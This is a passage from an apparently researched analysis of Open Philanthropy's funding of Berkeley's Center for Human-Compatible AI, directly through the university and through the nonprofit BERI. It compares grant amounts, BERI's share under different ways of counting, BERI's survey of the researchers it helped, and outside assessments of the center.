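Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than even the low estimate for the first year. Russell had about $2.1 million from other funders, most of it from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, but Open Philanthropy understood that he had already committed most of this money or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, which was months away and uncertain. It believed that Russell would not announce a center like this without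 substantial new funding, so CHAI might well not have opened in 2016 without the grant.

Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 percent chance that, within two years, the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, according to at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. The center could not have met the forecast on a smaller budget, even with excellent research. Open Philanthropy did not add the outcome to its page.

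The next direct grant was much smaller. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, it was $200,000 over two years, and CHAI planned to use it for research by graduate students and postdocs.

In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed the 2016 grant, about seven months before the original five years ended. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. This was more than twice the annual rate of the first grant but about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had thought the center could eventually use. Open Philanthropy expected CHAI to expand its research and student training. It named Nick Beckstead as the grant investigator but did not publish a budget, a forecast or an assessment of the first five years.

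Student training was already a large part of CHAI's work. Russell counted 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. In the same 18 months, six students finished doctorates and eight graduate students joined the center. The six did most of their training before the 2021 grant, so they are better evidence of what the 2016 grant and CHAI's other early funding helped achieve.

### The amounts side by side

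The table lists the direct grants and the three renewals to BERI.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years | Launching CHAI |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Not published | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Two years | Graduate student and postdoc research |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Two years | Machine learning researchers for one year, support for CHAI for two |
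| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Five years | Expanding research and student training |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Not published | Compute cluster, compute resources, part-time administrator |

BERI's share of the 2019–2022 grants is $2,081,160 ÷ ($2,081,160 + $12,155,246), or 14.6 percent. The figure depends on what one counts.

| Way of counting | BERI's share |
|---|---|
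| Grants recommended from 2019 to 2022 | 14.6% |
| The same, before a 2024 change to the 2021 grant | About 15.2% |
| The same, with BERI's general support added | 16.1% |
| All grants from 2016 to 2022, with the CHAI part of BERI's 2017 grant | 11.6% |
| Money for 2020 only, if recipients spent each grant evenly | About 23% |
| Money for 2021 only, if recipients spent each grant evenly | About 9% |

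The last two rows differ so much because the grants cover different periods. In 2020, CHAI was still funded by the 2016 grant, and BERI had the $705,000. The 2021 grant more than doubled the university's annual funding, while BERI received nothing new for CHAI until February 2022. Four of the five years of the 2021 grant fell after 2021, so the 14.6 percent compares BERI's money with a good deal of university money for later years.

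Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024 without publishing the old figure next to the new one. In June 2022, EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total funding for CHAI at over $17.1 million. The three direct grants now total $17.7 million, so the update probably added $500,000 to $600,000, which makes little difference to BERI's share.

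BERI's total excludes general support grants because CHAI was not their main purpose. In January 2020, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 for new collaborations. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support (2022)* records another $100,000 and mentions CHAI only as one of the groups BERI served. Some of this money may have paid for core staff who also helped CHAI, but there is no way to tell how much. Counting all of it as CHAI money would be wrong, and would raise BERI's share by only one and a half percentage points.

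The totals leave out money that reached CHAI's researchers in other ways. Open Philanthropy recommended a $775,000 gift to Berkeley for the laboratory of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators, and $1,443,540 to Hofvarpnir for the cluster that CHAI shared with Steinhardt's lab. If all the Hofvarpnir money were counted as help for CHAI, which would overstate CHAI's share, about 22 percent of the 2019–2022 total would have gone through outside nonprofits. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much of each grant the university or BERI kept for overhead.

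### The two grants of November 2019

In November 2019, Open Philanthropy funded students and postdocs through the university, and engineers and other help through BERI, both for two years. It could have made a single grant of $905,000 if it had thought the two routes were interchangeable.

The division makes practical sense. Only the university could admit doctoral students, and it was the natural employer for postdocs. A doctorate takes years, so a professor who admits a student needs long-term funding. Open Philanthropy similarly expected in 2016 that long-term support would help Russell recruit. BERI, by contrast, could hire an engineer for a trial period and let the job end with the project.

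BERI received three and a half times as much as the university that month, so funding through the nonprofit was not only for small purchases. But the university's $200,000 supplemented a 2016 grant that still had 21 months to run.

Open Philanthropy later made exceptions to this division. It funded research stipends for CHAI's interns through BERI, although interns are closer to students than to engineers. In 2025 it sent money for computing at Berkeley directly to the university.

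### BERI's survey of the people it helped

The best numbers on what BERI added come from BERI itself. In January 2022, a month before the compute grant, BERI asked 58 people at its 14 university collaborations what had happened to the projects it helped with. It received 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents reported that:

- 35 percent of the projects would not have happened without BERI;
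- 54 percent would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time or effort; and
- 1 percent became slower or harder because of BERI.

These effects are large, if the answers are right. They fit the two examples from 2017, in which BERI's help mostly saved researchers' time. The 1 percent comes from one person, who said BERI had hindered 20 percent of their projects. The other 22 people who answered that question said zero.

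The comments were mostly positive. One person praised BERI's help with processes that were otherwise "incredibly painful or impossible", and others mentioned quick replies and how little administration they had to do themselves. Among the few complaints, one respondent said they had sometimes received poor advice, and another had lost BERI's support after leaving an organization.

BERI chose the 58 people it surveyed and favored those it had helped recently, including 47 it had helped in 2021. Someone who gave up on BERI years earlier was less likely to get the survey, and people with no strong opinion were probably less likely to answer it. On the extreme assumption that all 30 people who did not reply would have answered zero to the first question, the 35 percent would fall to 17 percent.

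BERI also averaged people's percentages without weighting them by how many projects each person had, as it acknowledged. If one researcher said that their only project depended entirely on BERI, and another said that one of their ten did, the average would be 55 percent, even though only 2 of the 11 projects, or 18 percent, depended on BERI.

The biggest limitation for CHAI is that BERI did not publish results for each group, so CHAI's results might be better or worse than the average. CHAI had its own staff and several million dollars. Other groups may have had no administrator at all, and BERI's help could easily have mattered more to them.

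BERI's services were free, so respondents had a reason to want them to continue. But many other researchers wanted them too, and by early 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups, up from 14 at the time of the survey.

### Could direct money have done the same?

The survey compared having BERI's help with not having it. It did not cover what would have happened if the university had received the same money, which matters more to a funder choosing between BERI and the university.

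In January 2019, CHAI was about halfway through a five-year grant whose purpose was broad enough to include engineers. There are two likely reasons why it still needed the grant to BERI. It may already have committed its money to students and other researchers, in which case a larger direct grant might have worked just as well. Or it may have had trouble hiring engineers through the university, in which case BERI offered help that a larger direct grant could not. The slow hiring of CHAI's web contractor in 2017 is some evidence of hiring trouble, but it is only one case.

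Dewey, who had also investigated BERI's 2017 grant, wrote suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy published in December 2017. He advised them to support CHAI through BERI, or to contact the center directly if they planned to give a large amount, but did not explain why. For the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which BERI also helped, he thought extra money given through BERI was "slightly more flexible", but he did not believe the difference in effectiveness was "very significant". Beckstead also suggested that donors to the Oxford institute give through BERI.

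Dewey's view of Oxford may not apply to Berkeley, and he was advising individuals on relatively small gifts. But he knew BERI well and had already recommended money to it, so he had no obvious reason to play down its advantages. His comment suggests that giving through the nonprofit was modestly better than giving to the university when either could use the money. It could still have mattered a great deal for a job that the university could not do in time.

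Open Philanthropy later described BERI's role more strongly. Its description of a $70,000 grant from October 2023, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*, refers to services that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". BERI describes its own work in almost the same words. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy still accepted the argument for BERI's role six years after first funding it, but the description adds no new evidence.

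### Outside assessments

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends CHAI as one of the best options for donors concerned about AI safety. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* cites papers at a leading machine learning conference, former students' jobs at places such as Stanford and DeepMind, and the center's annual workshop. The workshop drew 85 people in 2019 and cost an estimated $1,000 per person.

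A donor who already knows Open Philanthropy's view learns little more from Founders Pledge's recommendation, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and names Dewey as the expert it defers to. Its evidence that CHAI was helping the field grow comes from Dewey's 2017 suggestions, and its judgment of Russell's focus on extreme risks comes from Open Philanthropy's 2016 page. Relying on specialists was reasonable for a small adviser. Founders Pledge also discloses that Open Philanthropy has made unrelated grants to it. It assessed CHAI's research and influence but did not assess BERI's services.

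The Long-Term Future Fund's early support for BERI was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy either. Beckstead managed the fund in 2017 while working at Open Philanthropy, and he later investigated the 2021 grant to CHAI.

A donor worried only about extreme risks could object that CHAI's interests are too broad. According to Russell, CHAI also offers advice on autonomous weapons, the future of employment and public health. Paying for engineers through BERI does not remove this objection, since CHAI's researchers choose the projects the engineers work on. A possible reply, based on Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for the center, is that the funder wanted AI safety to become a respectable part of mainstream computer science, and a center with wider interests may be better able to achieve that.

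Dewey offered two early signs that this was working. A leading machine learning conference had chosen CHAI's paper *Inverse Reward Design* for a talk in 2017, and CHAI's researchers reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral program in AI mentioned safety as a possible research subject. The conference's decision is the better evidence because the report about applicants came from CHAI itself.
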